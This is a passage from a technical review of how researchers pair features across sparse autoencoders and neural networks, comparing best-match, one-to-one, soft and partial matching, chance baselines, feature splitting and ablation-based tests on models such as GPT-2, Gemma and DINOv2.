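$$m + m(m-1)\,\bar c \ge m^2 t^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar c \ge \frac{mt^2 - 1}{m-1}.$$

At $t = 0.7$, three features that match the same hub must have an average pairwise cosine of at least 0.24. For ten features the minimum is 0.43, and it approaches 0.49 as the group grows. Random directions in 768 dimensions typically have cosines within a few hundredths of zero, so a hub can pass the threshold with many features only if those features form a cluster in their own SAE.

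Geometry thus makes large hubs unlikely at 0.7 unless an SAE has learned many similar features, but two features can still have the same best match. Both teams found close agreement empirically in the SAEs they trained. It could fail for SAEs with many near-copies, or where one SAE has a single feature for something that the other splits in two.

The optimal assignment can also break up a passing pair to raise the total, as it did with A1 and B1 in the three-by-three example. In Gerasimov and colleagues' results, this effect and competition between passing features together removed at most 2.2% of the matches.

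### The same partner twice can still be a poor match

Paulo and Belrose's test requires the encoder and decoder pairings to give the same partner and both cosines to reach 0.7. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) report these two conditions separately in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and paired each with an SAE of the same design trained on 500 million. The table shows their results on Google's Gemma 2 2B for BatchTopK SAEs, which limit the number of active features per batch instead of per token.

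| Training tokens | Same partner in both pairings | Same partner and both cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

At 5 million tokens, two thirds of the features got the same partner in both pairings, but the average decoder cosine was only 0.45. The two pairings can agree on the best available assignment even when the match is poor. In one such pair, from an SAE of a different type, the feature from the smaller training run responded to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while its partner responded to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code.

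A same-partner rate of two thirds needs to be compared with a baseline from unrelated SAEs that start training in the same way. Comparing it with random pairings, which would agree on only one feature on average, can overstate the evidence because a feature's encoder and decoder directions are usually related. Many SAEs start training with a decoder that is a transposed copy of the encoder. Before training, the encoder similarity matrix for two such SAEs is identical to the decoder similarity matrix, so the two pairings agree on every feature even though the SAEs have learned nothing.

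These percentages are also not directly comparable with results across seeds, because the SAEs probably started from the same weights, which would make it easier for features to match. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, both features have the same index (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other). With at least 16,384 features in each SAE, this would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different weights.

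Paulo and Belrose describe a similar problem with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. Its developers told them that every SAE started from the same seed. An earlier study had matched Gemma Scope features between adjacent layers, and Paulo and Belrose warn that its results probably depend on the shared seed.

### What random dictionaries score

Two random directions in a language model's activation space almost never have a cosine above the 0.7 threshold. In $d$ dimensions, their cosine has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.036 for GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The best match among 16,384 random directions would average about 0.14. The match rates of 30% to 75% are therefore far above chance under either rule.

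SAE features could also match across seeds because the training procedure favours certain directions regardless of what the model has learned. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and applied the same best-match rule. Over a wide range of thresholds, the share of stable features collapsed, while it remained large for SAEs on the trained GPT-2. Automatically written descriptions of the random model's features could still score well, so a high-scoring description is not evidence that a feature will reappear with another seed.

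Smaller networks have a much higher chance level. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar R and Honnavar (2026) trained SAEs with 512 features on 128-unit layers of networks that solve differential equations, and compared three seeds. Under optimal assignment, the mean decoder cosine was 0.265 to 0.270, compared with 0.255 for two random dictionaries of the same size.

Using best match for the baseline would have hidden even this small difference. The largest of 512 cosines between random vectors in 128 dimensions averages about 0.265, so switching from one-to-one assignment to best match changes the random score by about as much as training does.

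Patil and colleagues attribute the low cosines to the layers' activity occupying only about three to five effective dimensions, which lets many different sets of directions reconstruct it equally well. They found much better agreement in where features were active, with a mean correlation of 0.81 to 0.86 between each feature's activation and that of its best match in another SAE. They conclude that the features' behaviour reproduces even though their directions do not.

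This comparison changes both the quantity compared and the matching method, because it uses optimal assignment for the directions and best match for the activations. The high correlations also need their own chance level, because when activity has so few effective dimensions, 512 candidates may include a close match for almost any feature. SAEs with random weights applied to the same activations would be a better baseline than random directions, which would be wrong here.

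### A single score for two dictionaries

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAE researchers should routinely report how consistent features are across seeds. They propose the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, which is the mean absolute cosine under optimal assignment. For two SAEs with $N$ features each,

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{N}\max_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\cos(a_i, b_{\sigma(i)})\big|.$$

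They chose a one-to-one rule because they define consistent dictionaries as ones that differ only in the order and scale of their features. They adapt a theorem from earlier work to show that two SAEs must be consistent under three conditions. Both SAEs must reconstruct the data exactly with at most $k$ active features per example, no two different sets of $k$ or fewer coefficients may produce the same activation, and the data must cover enough combinations of features.

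The absolute value makes the score slightly too high for SAEs, because two features that point in opposite directions count as a perfect match. Most SAEs have only non-negative coefficients, so a feature cannot replace one that points the opposite way.

Song and colleagues first tested the score on artificial data with 16 known features in 8 dimensions. TopK SAEs scored 0.97 against the known features. Standard SAEs, which keep most coefficients at zero by penalizing their sum (an L1 penalty), scored 0.63. The score between SAEs with different seeds followed the same trend as the score against the known features, so Song and colleagues recommend using it on real models, whose true features are unknown.

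The artificial data do not meet the theorem's conditions. With 16 features and 3 active at a time, the theorem requires about 940,000 suitable examples, but the experiment used 50,000. The theorem therefore does not explain the high TopK score, though the score is still independent evidence.

The chance level in this experiment is also high. For two sets of 16 random directions in 8 dimensions, the expected mean absolute cosine is 0.68 under best match and about 0.58 under the row-by-row procedure described earlier, so the chance level under optimal assignment lies between these values. The standard SAE's score of 0.63 is in this range, so the SAE may have recovered almost nothing.

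For TopK SAEs on language-model activations, Song and colleagues report a mean score of about 0.80, which is far above chance. The match rate can't be determined from this mean. Every feature could have a partner at 0.80, or two thirds could have a perfect partner and the rest a partner at 0.40. At a threshold of 0.7, the match rate would be 100% in the first case and 67% in the second. The two peaks that Paulo and Belrose found suggest that real SAEs can be closer to the second case.

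Near-copies of features can also inflate the score under one-to-one assignment. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder with a separate search for the best coefficients for each input, and added a penalty for similar features that are active together. On the image model CLIP, the full method scored a mean decoder cosine of 0.78 across seeds under optimal assignment. Without the penalty, the score rose to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 features were near-copies of others, compared with one in the full method. Removing the copies lowered the 0.85 score.

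Both SAEs have copies of some features, so one-to-one assignment can still count the same agreement more than once. If each SAE has five copies of one easily learned feature, the optimal assignment can pair all five with close partners and count five matches. One-to-one assignment penalises copies only when one SAE has more of them than the other. Reporting the number of near-copies alongside the score, as Choi and colleagues do, makes the problem visible.

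### Pairing by activation instead of direction

All these scores depend on directions, but Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that the cosine between two features' decoder directions places no limit on how similar their activations are, even if both SAEs reconstruct the data exactly. For example, two SAEs might both use one direction for two features, one active on questions and the other on statements. The question feature of the first SAE and the statement feature of the second then have a cosine of 1 but are never active on the same input. Conversely, two features at right angles can be active on exactly the same inputs.

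Choi and colleagues tested how much this matters. They recorded each feature's mean activation on each of 50,000 images and called these values the feature's footprint. They then paired features with the Hungarian algorithm twice, once using the cosines between decoders and once using the cosines between footprints. The table shows the mean decoder cosine under each pairing for four of their seven methods on CLIP.

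| Method | Paired by direction | Paired by footprint |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues' method | 0.780 | 0.769 |
| MP-SAE | 0.694 | 0.644 |
| iSAE | 0.683 | 0.658 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.271 | 0.189 |

The mean decoder cosine could not rise, because pairing by direction already maximizes it. The size of the fall indicates how much the two pairings disagree. It was small for the method with the most consistent features and about 30% for the method with the least consistent. Features with a close counterpart therefore seem to get similar partners under either measure, while the choice of measure matters more for the others.

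In Choi and colleagues' figures, the seven methods rank in nearly the same order under both pairings. They describe the ranking as the same, but MP-SAE and iSAE change places in decoder cosine. The order does stay the same for the two scores based on activations. Neither pairing shows whether two features have the same effect on the model's output, and *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes reporting a separate output test alongside the cosines.

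### The rule compared with other choices

In these experiments, the pairing rule changed the match rate much less than other choices did. The rows below measure different things, so they allow only a rough comparison of effect sizes. As before, a "stable" feature is one that reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs.

| What changes | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best match to optimal assignment (GPT-2) | Average match rate | 75% | 73–75% |
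| Standard SAE to TopK, with about 63 active features (GPT-2) | Stable features | 81% | 52% |
| 32 to 80 active features in a TopK SAE (GPT-2) | Stable features | 62% | 50% |
| Threshold of 0.7 to 0.5 (Qwen3-8B) | Shared features | 18% | 49% |
| 5 million to 50 million training tokens (Gemma 2 2B) | Shared features | 2% | 29% |

The first three rows come from Gerasimov and colleagues and the last two from Ghosh and colleagues. In the Qwen3-8B row, which covers BatchTopK SAEs trained on 50 million tokens, the SAEs and the pairs stay the same and only the threshold changes. Raising the threshold on GPT-2 also lowered the stable share for every type of SAE Gerasimov and colleagues tested, but did not change the order of the types.

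The effect of SAE type varies between studies. Paulo and Belrose also found that standard SAEs shared more features than TopK SAEs on GPT-2. TopK SAEs did better on Song and colleagues' artificial data, and Choi and colleagues found that they had a slightly higher mean cosine on CLIP (0.558, against 0.525 for standard SAEs). Higher stability can also come with worse reconstruction. The standard SAE in the table explained 83% of the variance in GPT-2's activations, compared with 89% for the TopK SAE. Standard SAEs tended to have more near-copies in Choi and colleagues' experiments, which could explain some of their apparent stability elsewhere.

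When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

Wider SAEs generally share a smaller fraction of their features across random seeds. Paulo and Belrose found this on Pythia-160M while keeping other settings fixed. The 30% of features shared in their Llama 3 8B result is weaker evidence about width, because the language model changed too. In artificial data with 768 dimensions, Choi and colleagues increased both the number of true features and the width of the SAE from 3,072 to 12,288. The mean cosine similarity between a TopK SAE's features and the true ones fell from 0.98 to 0.18, close to the chance level of about 0.14.

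The pairing rule therefore accounts for at most about two of the 33 percentage points between the 42% reported by Paulo and Belrose and the 75% reported by Gerasimov and colleagues. The two studies also differ in language model, layer, width and amount of training data, and Paulo and Belrose require agreement between encoder and decoder as well as a high cosine. Applying both tests to the same SAEs would show how much of the gap comes from the stricter test.

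## Pairing when the two sides have different numbers of units or divide features differently

The seed studies compared SAEs with equal numbers of features, so a one-to-one rule could give every feature a partner. If A has 1,000 units and B has 2,000, one-to-one pairing leaves at least 1,000 of B's units unpaired, however similar the networks are. The match rate then depends on which network's units are the denominator. If B contains a perfect copy of every unit of A, the one-to-one rate is 100% of A's units but 50% of B's. Best match doesn't have this limit, because several of B's units can share a partner in A.

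### When one side splits a feature

B's extra units may respond to things that no unit in A responds to, or they may divide A's features more finely. Researchers call the finer division feature splitting, where a wide SAE has several narrow features in place of a smaller SAE's single broad one. In a hypothetical case, a small SAE has one feature for month names, while a wider SAE on the same model has one for January to June and another for July to December.

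Suppose also that each feature is simply on or off. The broad feature is on for a share $p$ of all tokens, and a narrow feature is on for a share $q$ of those. Their activation correlation is

$$\sqrt{q}\,\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{1-qp}} \approx \sqrt{q},$$

where the approximation holds for rare features. If the two halves of the year come up equally often, each narrow feature correlates with the months feature at about 0.71.

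At a threshold of 0.7, best match from the wide SAE to the small one counts both narrow features as matched. A one-to-one rule counts only one and either leaves the other unpaired or pairs it with an unrelated feature. When matching starts from the small SAE, the months feature has a counterpart under either rule. The 2015 example of six face filters against five has the same structure.

The threshold can matter more than the pairing rule. If the wide SAE has three equally common narrow features instead of two, each correlates with the broad one at 0.58. None passes the threshold under any rule, even though the wide SAE covers every month. If two narrow features split the broad one 80/20, the correlations are 0.89 and 0.45, and only the more common feature passes. Splitting alone can therefore cause a low match rate between SAEs of different widths.

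### Many-to-one and one-to-one pairs across language models

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested whether SAE features that respond to the same text in two language models also have similar geometric arrangements. They compared SAEs from pairs of models such as Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, or Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. They paired each feature with the feature in the other model whose activations correlated most with its own, then used two scores to compare the decoder directions of the paired features.

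Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each list of directions to its main dimensions. It then finds weighted sums of those dimensions that correlate as strongly as possible across the pairs, and averages the correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distances between all features within each SAE and correlates the two sets of distances. Neither score requires the two models to share an activation space, but both depend on how the features are paired.

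Lan and colleagues computed scores using best match, then computed them again after removing pairs that shared a partner. They call the remaining pairs "1-to-1", but this is not an assignment, because the removed features don't get a different partner. Son and colleagues instead used greedy one-to-one matching, which gives every feature on the smaller side a partner. The table shows scores for single pairs of layers.

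| Comparison | Score | Best match | Exclusive partners | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M layer 2, Pythia-160M layer 3 (Lan and colleagues) | SVCCA | 0.03 | 0.35 | – |
| Gemma 2 2B layer 11, 9B layer 21 (Lan and colleagues) | SVCCA | – | 0.70 | 0.009 |
| Gemma 2 2B layer 14, 9B layer 19 (Son and colleagues) | SVCCA | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.005–0.034 |

The random range in the last row covers all of Son and colleagues' layer pairs. Their highest RSA scores, 0.20 under best match and 0.22 under the greedy rule, were much lower than their SVCCA scores.

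Lan and colleagues call the jump from 0.03 to 0.35 an anomaly. For most layer pairs, removing shared partners raised the scores slightly, and for a few it lowered them. Both teams found the highest scores between middle layers under both rules.

Requiring exclusive partners often raised the SVCCA and RSA scores, even though it can never raise a unit's similarity under the measure used for pairing, which here is activation correlation. SVCCA and RSA measure something else once the pairs are fixed. If two features of A share a partner, B's list contains the same direction twice. The distance between the two entries is then zero in B but positive in A, which lowers the agreement. Lan and colleagues similarly suggest that many-to-one pairs add noise by collapsing a region of one space to a point in the other.

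### Filtering pairs before scoring

Lan and colleagues also dropped features whose five strongest activations included punctuation, spaces or padding. They then dropped pairs whose strongest activations had no words in common and pairs with a correlation below 0.1. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained after all the filters, but only 7% did in a comparison of two Llama models.

Filtering features can change the score more than changing the pairing rule does. In one test, Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs with different seeds on a one-layer model trained on simple stories. Best match gave an SVCCA score of 0.73 in one direction and 0.80 in the other. Removing features that responded to full stops and padding raised both scores to 0.94, whereas removing features for seven randomly chosen tokens left the 0.73 score unchanged. Also removing pairs that shared a partner made little difference.

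Lan and colleagues suggest that a feature active on an exclamation mark may really carry information about the words before it. Two such features can then correlate because both are active on the same punctuation, even if one represents names and the other represents food.

A filtered score describes only the pairs that remain. If SVCCA is 0.70 on a fifth of the features, the other four fifths could have no counterparts, so readers need the share of pairs kept as well as the score. Requiring paired features to share a word also selects pairs that are already alike. The score then measures whether features that respond to the same words are arranged similarly in the two SAEs, rather than how many features the SAEs share.

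Filtering can also raise the chance level, because chance agreement tends to produce higher SVCCA scores when there are fewer pairs. In one comparison of Pythia layers, the real pairing of 228 features related to time scored 0.59, while random pairings averaged 0.05. For 24 features related to emotions, the real pairing scored 0.83 and random pairings averaged 0.15. For 21 country features in two Gemma models, the real pairing scored 0.39 and random pairings averaged 0.17, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.07).

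The average similarity between partners also differs from their geometric agreement, which SVCCA measures. Son and colleagues found that filtering raised the highest mean activation correlation from 0.70 to 0.74, but this figure measures only average similarity. Lan and colleagues found pairs with a mean correlation of about 0.6 and an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

The random baselines in both studies shuffle the partners among the selected features. This tests whether the pairing matters, but not whether the selection would produce a high score for unrelated models. Lan and colleagues came closer to that test by applying the same pairing and filters to SAEs on Pythia-70M and SAEs on a copy whose weights, except for the embeddings, were random. The scores were very low. Only about 1% of pairs survived the filters, but this is weaker evidence than the low scores, because with their own SAEs,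 trained on relatively little data, only 2% to 4% of pairs survived even between trained models.

They also compared SAEs of different widths, such as 16,000 features with 32,000, and found no clear trend in the scores. They did not test for feature splitting, and their filter would tend to hide it. If each feature in the wider SAE is matched to its best partner in the narrower one, the specific features that make up one broad feature share a partner, and the filter removes pairs with shared partners. Listing those groups before filtering would be a better way to look for splits.

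### Soft matching

Khosla and Williams designed soft matching for networks of different sizes. It gives each unit of A a weight of $1/N_A$ and each unit of B a weight of $1/N_B$, so both sides have a total weight of 1. A unit can split its weight over several partners, but all of it has to go somewhere. If $P_{ij}$ is the weight that units $i$ and $j$ share, the score is

$$s = \max_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij} S_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j P_{ij} = \frac{1}{N_A}, \quad \sum_i P_{ij} = \frac{1}{N_B}, \quad P_{ij} \ge 0.$$

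This is an optimal transport problem. Khosla and Williams compare it to shipping goods from one set of warehouses to another at the lowest total cost, where every sender must ship all its stock and every receiver must receive its full quota.

When both sides have $N$ units, as with two SAEs of equal width, soft matching reduces to the optimal one-to-one assignment. The score is linear in the plan $P$, so some optimal plan lies at a corner of the set of allowed plans. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, these corners are the permutation matrices scaled by $1/N$.

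With unequal sizes, it can give a lower score than all the other rules. Suppose A has two units and B has three:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| **A2** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Each unit of A has a weight of 1/2 and each unit of B a weight of 1/3. A1 can therefore take all of B1 but only half of B2, and A2 has to take the other half along with B3. The score is

$$\tfrac13(0.9) + \tfrac16(0.8) + \tfrac16(0.2) + \tfrac13(0.7) = 0.70.$$

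| Rule | Pairs | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Best match from A | A1–B1, A2–B3 | 0.80 |
| Best match from B | B1–A1, B2–A1, B3–A2 | 0.80 |
| One-to-one, B2 left out | A1–B1, A2–B3 | 0.80 |
| Soft matching | A1 with B1 and half of B2; A2 with B3 and half of B2 | 0.70 |

The order in the table holds for every matrix. Multiplying a soft plan by $N_A$, where A is the smaller side, gives a fractional version of a one-to-one pairing. Its total cannot exceed that of the best one-to-one pairing, which cannot score higher than best match from A. Soft matching also cannot score higher than best match from B, because moving all of a B unit's weight to its most similar partner never lowers the score.

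If B1 and B2 are two halves of A1's feature, the drop from 0.80 to 0.70 is a penalty for uneven splitting, the only kind of splitting that soft matching penalises. If B also split A2's feature into two units with a similarity of 0.7 each, each unit of A would have exactly enough weight for its own two halves. The score would then be 0.775, the same as best match from B. Soft matching therefore handles a larger SAE well if the SAE splits every feature into the same number of parts, but not if it splits only some features.

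Soft matching is symmetric, so exchanging A and B does not change the score. Khosla and Williams also define a distance by minimising the weighted average of squared differences between the units' activations and taking the square root. For centred activations scaled to length one, this distance is $\sqrt{2-2s}$. The distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance from X to Y is never more than the distance from X to Z plus the distance from Z to Y.

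They illustrate why this matters with three small networks. X and Y have three units each, and no unit of X resembles any unit of Y. Z has six units, which are copies of all the units in X and Y. Best match gives a similarity of 1 from X to Z and from Y to Z, but 0 from X to Y. One-to-one pairing that leaves surplus units out gives the same results. A wide layer can therefore look similar to layers that don't resemble each other, and a reader who treats the scores like distances would wrongly infer that X resembles Y. Soft matching gives 0.5 for X with Z and for Y with Z, because half the weight of each unit in X or Y has to go to an unrelated unit in Z.

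The best-match score from X to Z still correctly reflects that Z contains everything in X. From Z to X, the score is 0.5, because only three of Z's six units have a counterpart in X. The odd result comes from using a measure of containment as a measure of overall similarity. Soft matching suits clustering many networks by similarity, while best match suits checking whether a larger network has kept the features of a smaller one.

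Khosla and Williams tested whether the scores depend on individual units by gradually rotating one network's activations, which mixes its units but preserves the overall geometry. The soft-matching score fell as the rotation increased, even between image classifiers with different architectures. The rotated network is a useful baseline because it keeps everything the two networks share except the match between individual units.

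Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, tested how well several measures separate 35 image models by architecture and type of training. Average similarity was 3.59 standard deviations higher within families than between them for soft matching, and 3.95 higher for RSA. The study did not include best match, so it doesn't show whether fixing the weights separates models better than letting units share partners.

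Wu and colleagues also score the soft plan differently. They take a weighted sum of each unit's partners and correlate the unit with that sum. In the months example, the two narrow features add up exactly to the broad feature, so the correlation is 1, whereas the average of the two separate correlations is 0.71. This score can therefore detect a split feature, but only when predicting the broad feature from the narrow ones.

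Networks can also differ in their number of layers. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, apply soft matching first to the units of every pair of layers and then to the layers themselves. They use the resulting plan to predict one model's activations from the other's on held-out text. For Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, the predictions had a mean correlation of 0.558 with the actual activations, compared with 0.505 when each layer was predicted from only the best layer in the other model. But shuffling the layer matches still gave 0.510, and the shuffled plan beat the single best layer in four of the six model pairs. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from averaging predictions over several layers rather than from matching the right ones.

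### Letting units stay unmatched

Soft matching requires all of every unit's weight to be matched, even if the unit is pure noise. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026) remove this requirement in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*. Their method matches only a chosen share $s$ of the total weight and treats the row and column totals as upper limits. In the two-by-three example, setting $s = 5/6$ removes the poor link between A2 and B2, and the average similarity over the matched weight returns to 0.80.

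The method was tested on a simulated reference network of 100 units and two simulated models. The larger model contained counterparts of all 100 reference units, plus 60 noise units. The smaller model had 100 units, 80 of which had counterparts in the reference network.

| Rule | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Soft matching | 0.339 | 0.415 |
| Partial soft matching | 0.715 | 0.645 |

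Kapoor and colleagues consider the larger model the correct choice, so they count this result as a failure of soft matching. Whether it is one depends on what the extra units are. If they are noise, ignoring them makes sense. If they are real features that the reference network lacks, the larger model's lower score is reasonable, because 38% of it has no counterpart, compared with 20% of the smaller model. Best match from the reference network should also favour the larger model, which has counterparts for all 100 reference units.

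To choose $s$, Kapoor and colleagues compute the matching cost for a range of values and pick the point where the curve bends most sharply. In a simulation with 100 shared units in populations of 120 and 190, this gave a value of 90/190, the share of noise units in the larger population. They warn that the choice is unreliable when the curve has no clear bend.

The average similarity over the matched weight rises or stays the same as $s$ falls, because the method drops the least useful links first. A partial score should therefore be reported with its $s$, just as a filtered SVCCA score should be reported with the share of pairs kept. Kapoor and colleagues matched small volumes of brain tissue, called voxels, between two people and counted how often partners came from the same visual region. For one pair of regions, partial matching raised this share from 83% to 97% but used only 42% of the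 voxels. Partial matching also no longer satisfies the triangle inequality.

A simpler option is to compute the full matching and then drop the weakest pairs. Kapoor and colleagues report that this did much worse than partial matching on two ResNet-18 image classifiers that differed only in random seed. This is surprising because the full matching is one-to-one when widths are equal, and keeping only its strongest pairs cannot lower the average correlation. Their pseudocode sorts the correlations and keeps the first $k$ units. If the sort is ascending, those are the weakest units, so a sorting error might explain the result.

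Another option is to penalise unmatched weight instead of fixing its amount. *Shape-of-You* (2026), a study on matching points between images, describes this as unbalanced optimal transport. A parameter $\rho$ sets the penalty for deviating from the required row and column totals. A very large $\rho$ gives ordinary soft matching, while a small one lets poorly matched units drop out. Researchers still have to choose how much to leave out, but by setting $\rho$ instead of $s$.

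### The same features in different mixtures

Two networks can also share all their features and still have few matching units when each neuron mixes several features, which is called superposition. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla work out how much the scores drop when the two networks mix their features differently.

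Suppose the features $z_1, z_2, \dots$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A unit that mixes $n$ of them equally has the activation $(z_1 + \dots + z_n)/\sqrt{n}$, so its correlation with a unit that represents only $z_1$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

This gives 0.71 for two features, 0.58 for three and 0.50 for four, the same values as when a broad feature is split evenly into $n$ rare ones. Letting units share partners does not raise these correlations, because no single-feature unit correlates more strongly with the mixture. Any rule that scores one partner at a time therefore understates what the networks share.

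The same problem arises when both networks mix features. Suppose the units of A combine features 1 and 2, features 3 and 4, and so on, while those of B combine features 2 and 3, features 4 and 5, and so on, ending with the last feature and the first. Each unit shares one of its two features with its best partner, and their correlation is 0.5. Best match and optimal assignment therefore both give a mean correlation of 0.5, although the two networks represent the same features. Predicting a unit of B from both units of A that overlap with it raises the correlation only to 0.71.

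Longon and colleagues prove that recovering the original features exactly from each network would give a one-to-one score of 1. The proof requires that only a few features are active at a time and that different combinations of features produce distinguishable mixtures. SAEs recover the features only approximately, so Longon and colleagues tested how much SAEs help in practice.

They first trained small networks to compress 64 artificial features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons and reconstruct them. Each feature was active 10% of the time. For each size, they trained two networks with different seeds and compared how the networks distributed the features both represented. Almost all neurons had a best match below 0.5, so the two networks had mixed the same features differently.

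They then trained an SAE with 64 features on each network and applied soft matching to the SAE features instead of the neurons. The score rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons, approaching 1 for those with 32. It fell for the networks with 8 neurons, perhaps because the two small networks represented few of the same features. Best match gave similar results, as expected if the main obstacle was the mixing rather than competition for partners.

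The results for real image networks were more mixed. Longon and colleagues compared two ResNet50 networks with each other, and two vision transformers with each other, with each pair differing only in random seed. Using SAE features raised the soft-matching score in the deep layer of both architectures and in the middle layer of the transformer, but lowered it in the middle layer of ResNet50. They suggest that the simpler features in that layer were already fairly separate, so the SAE's errors outweighed its benefits.

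An SAE changes the number of units and how often they are active, which could affect the score even if the SAE recovers no shared features. As a control, Longon and colleagues paired trained SAEs on one network with random-weight SAEs on the other. This control has the same size and sparsity, but only one side's SAEs are trained, so it cannot rule out that training two SAEs makes their features alike for reasons unrelated to what the networks learned. SAEs trained on untrained networks, which Lan and colleagues and Gerasimov and colleagues used, would be a stronger control.

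Linear regression gave different results. SAE features from one network usually predicted the other network's neurons better than neurons did, but they usually predicted the other network's SAE features less well than neurons predicted neurons. The researchers attribute this second result to errors in both SAEs. A higher matching score after using SAEs therefore means that the units are easier to pair, not that the two sets share more information.

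Longon and colleagues also reduced the effect of chance on best match by scoring it on held-out data. They divided the inputs into five parts, chose each unit's partner using four parts, and computed the correlation on the fifth. For unrelated units, this lowers the average correlation from the 0.10 calculated earlier for 1,000 inputs and 1,000 candidates to about zero. Held-out scoring does not remove matches due to a common factor such as brightness, because that factor also affects the held-out images.

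Scoring on held-out inputs also removes the guarantee that best match scores at least as high as one-to-one assignment. The partner with the highest correlation on the inputs used for pairing may not have the highest on the held-out inputs, so a one-to-one pairing can score higher on them.

This method would be especially useful for rare SAE features. Lan and colleagues chose partners using 22,500 to 30,000 tokens in their main Pythia and Gemma comparisons. A feature that is active on one token in a thousand would be active only 20 to 30 times in such a sample, so a few coincidences could determine its partner. Their results for Pythia were similar with 90,000 tokens, but measuring the correlations again on new text would show how many individual pairs remain correlated.

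## Whether paired units do the same job

Remeasuring a pair's correlation on new data shows whether the match arose by chance, but not whether the two units affect the rest of the network in the same way. An SAE feature acts on the model through its contribution, its decoder direction multiplied by its coefficient on each token. If two features share a direction but are active on different tokens, as in Suvorikova and colleagues' example of questions and statements, removing one changes the model differently from removing the other.

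In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), Karl Li tested whether paired features do the same job by removing a feature and its partner separately and comparing the effects.

### Removing a feature and its partner

The study used DINOv2 and SigLIP, two vision encoders that turn each patch of an image into a vector (a token) and update it over twelve layers. In each of three settings, Karl Li trained five SAEs on the same layer with different seeds and sampled 128 features from each. Li then used the Hungarian algorithm on the cosine similarities between decoder vectors to match each sampled feature with one partner in each of the other four SAEs, giving 2,560 pairs per setting.

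To remove a feature, Karl Li subtracted its contribution from every token at that layer and let the later layers run on what remained. Let $\delta_i$ be the change this causes in the encoder's output, and $\delta'_{\pi(i)}$ the change from removing the partner instead. The output error of the pair is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta'_{\pi(i)} - \delta_i\|^2}{\sum \|\delta_i\|^2},$$

where both sums run over 500 images that neither SAE had seen in training. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A partner whose removal changes the output in the same direction but only half as much would just pass.

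| Setting | Both cosines above 0.7 | Partner passes | Up to eight features pass | Weighted sum of all features passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 layer 6, 6,144 features | 512 (20%) | 304 (12%) | 304 (12%) | 345 (13%) |
| SigLIP layer 11, 6,144 features | 1,338 (52%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,058 (41%) | 1,104 (43%) |
| DINOv2 layer 11, 3,072 features | 2,016 (79%) | 1,790 (70%) | 1,795 (70%) | 1,852 (72%) |

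The first column gives the number of pairs whose encoder and decoder cosines both exceed 0.7, which is close to the test Paulo and Belrose used. Every pair that passed the output test met this condition, but 11% to 41% of the pairs that met it failed the output test, depending on the setting. The usual cosine threshold therefore overstates how many features have a partner with the same effect.

The error at the edited layer, before the later layers run, helps to explain these failures. It equals

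$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' coefficients across all tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of the coefficients' overall sizes. Even with the most favourable $r$, the error is $1 - (c\rho)^2$, so it can be 0.25 or less only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 cannot reach that level even if both features are active on exactly the same tokens. A bound of 0.5 would require $c\rho$ of at least 0.71, which is closer to the usual threshold. At that bound, 16%, 46% and 75% of pairs passed the output test, still somewhat below the shares that passed on cosines.

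Almost no pairs passed in the controls. When the second SAE's decoder directions were frozen at their random starting values, none of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. In two settings, Karl Li also trained SAEs on random vectors with the same covariance as the real tokens, and one of 5,120 pairs passed. The Hungarian algorithm still picked the best available partners in both controls, so they show how often pairs pass under the same pairing rule when there are no learned counterparts. Shuffling the partners among trained features also gave no passes in 4,608 pairs, but this is weaker evidence because a randomly chosen feature would hardly ever pass such a strict test.

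Another check used copies of the SAEs with the same decoder directions but with the encoder weights shuffled among the features. Each feature therefore had a partner with a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none of the pairs passed.

The wide range of pass rates is harder to explain. The SAEs with the lowest rate had 552 active features per token on average, compared with 223 and 76 in the other two settings, but the settings also differ in layer, encoder or width. Each SAE was trained for many passes over only 4,000 images, or about a million tokens for DINOv2. Ghosh and colleagues found that in language models, features are much more likely to match when there is more training data, so SAEs trained on more images might have higher pass rates.

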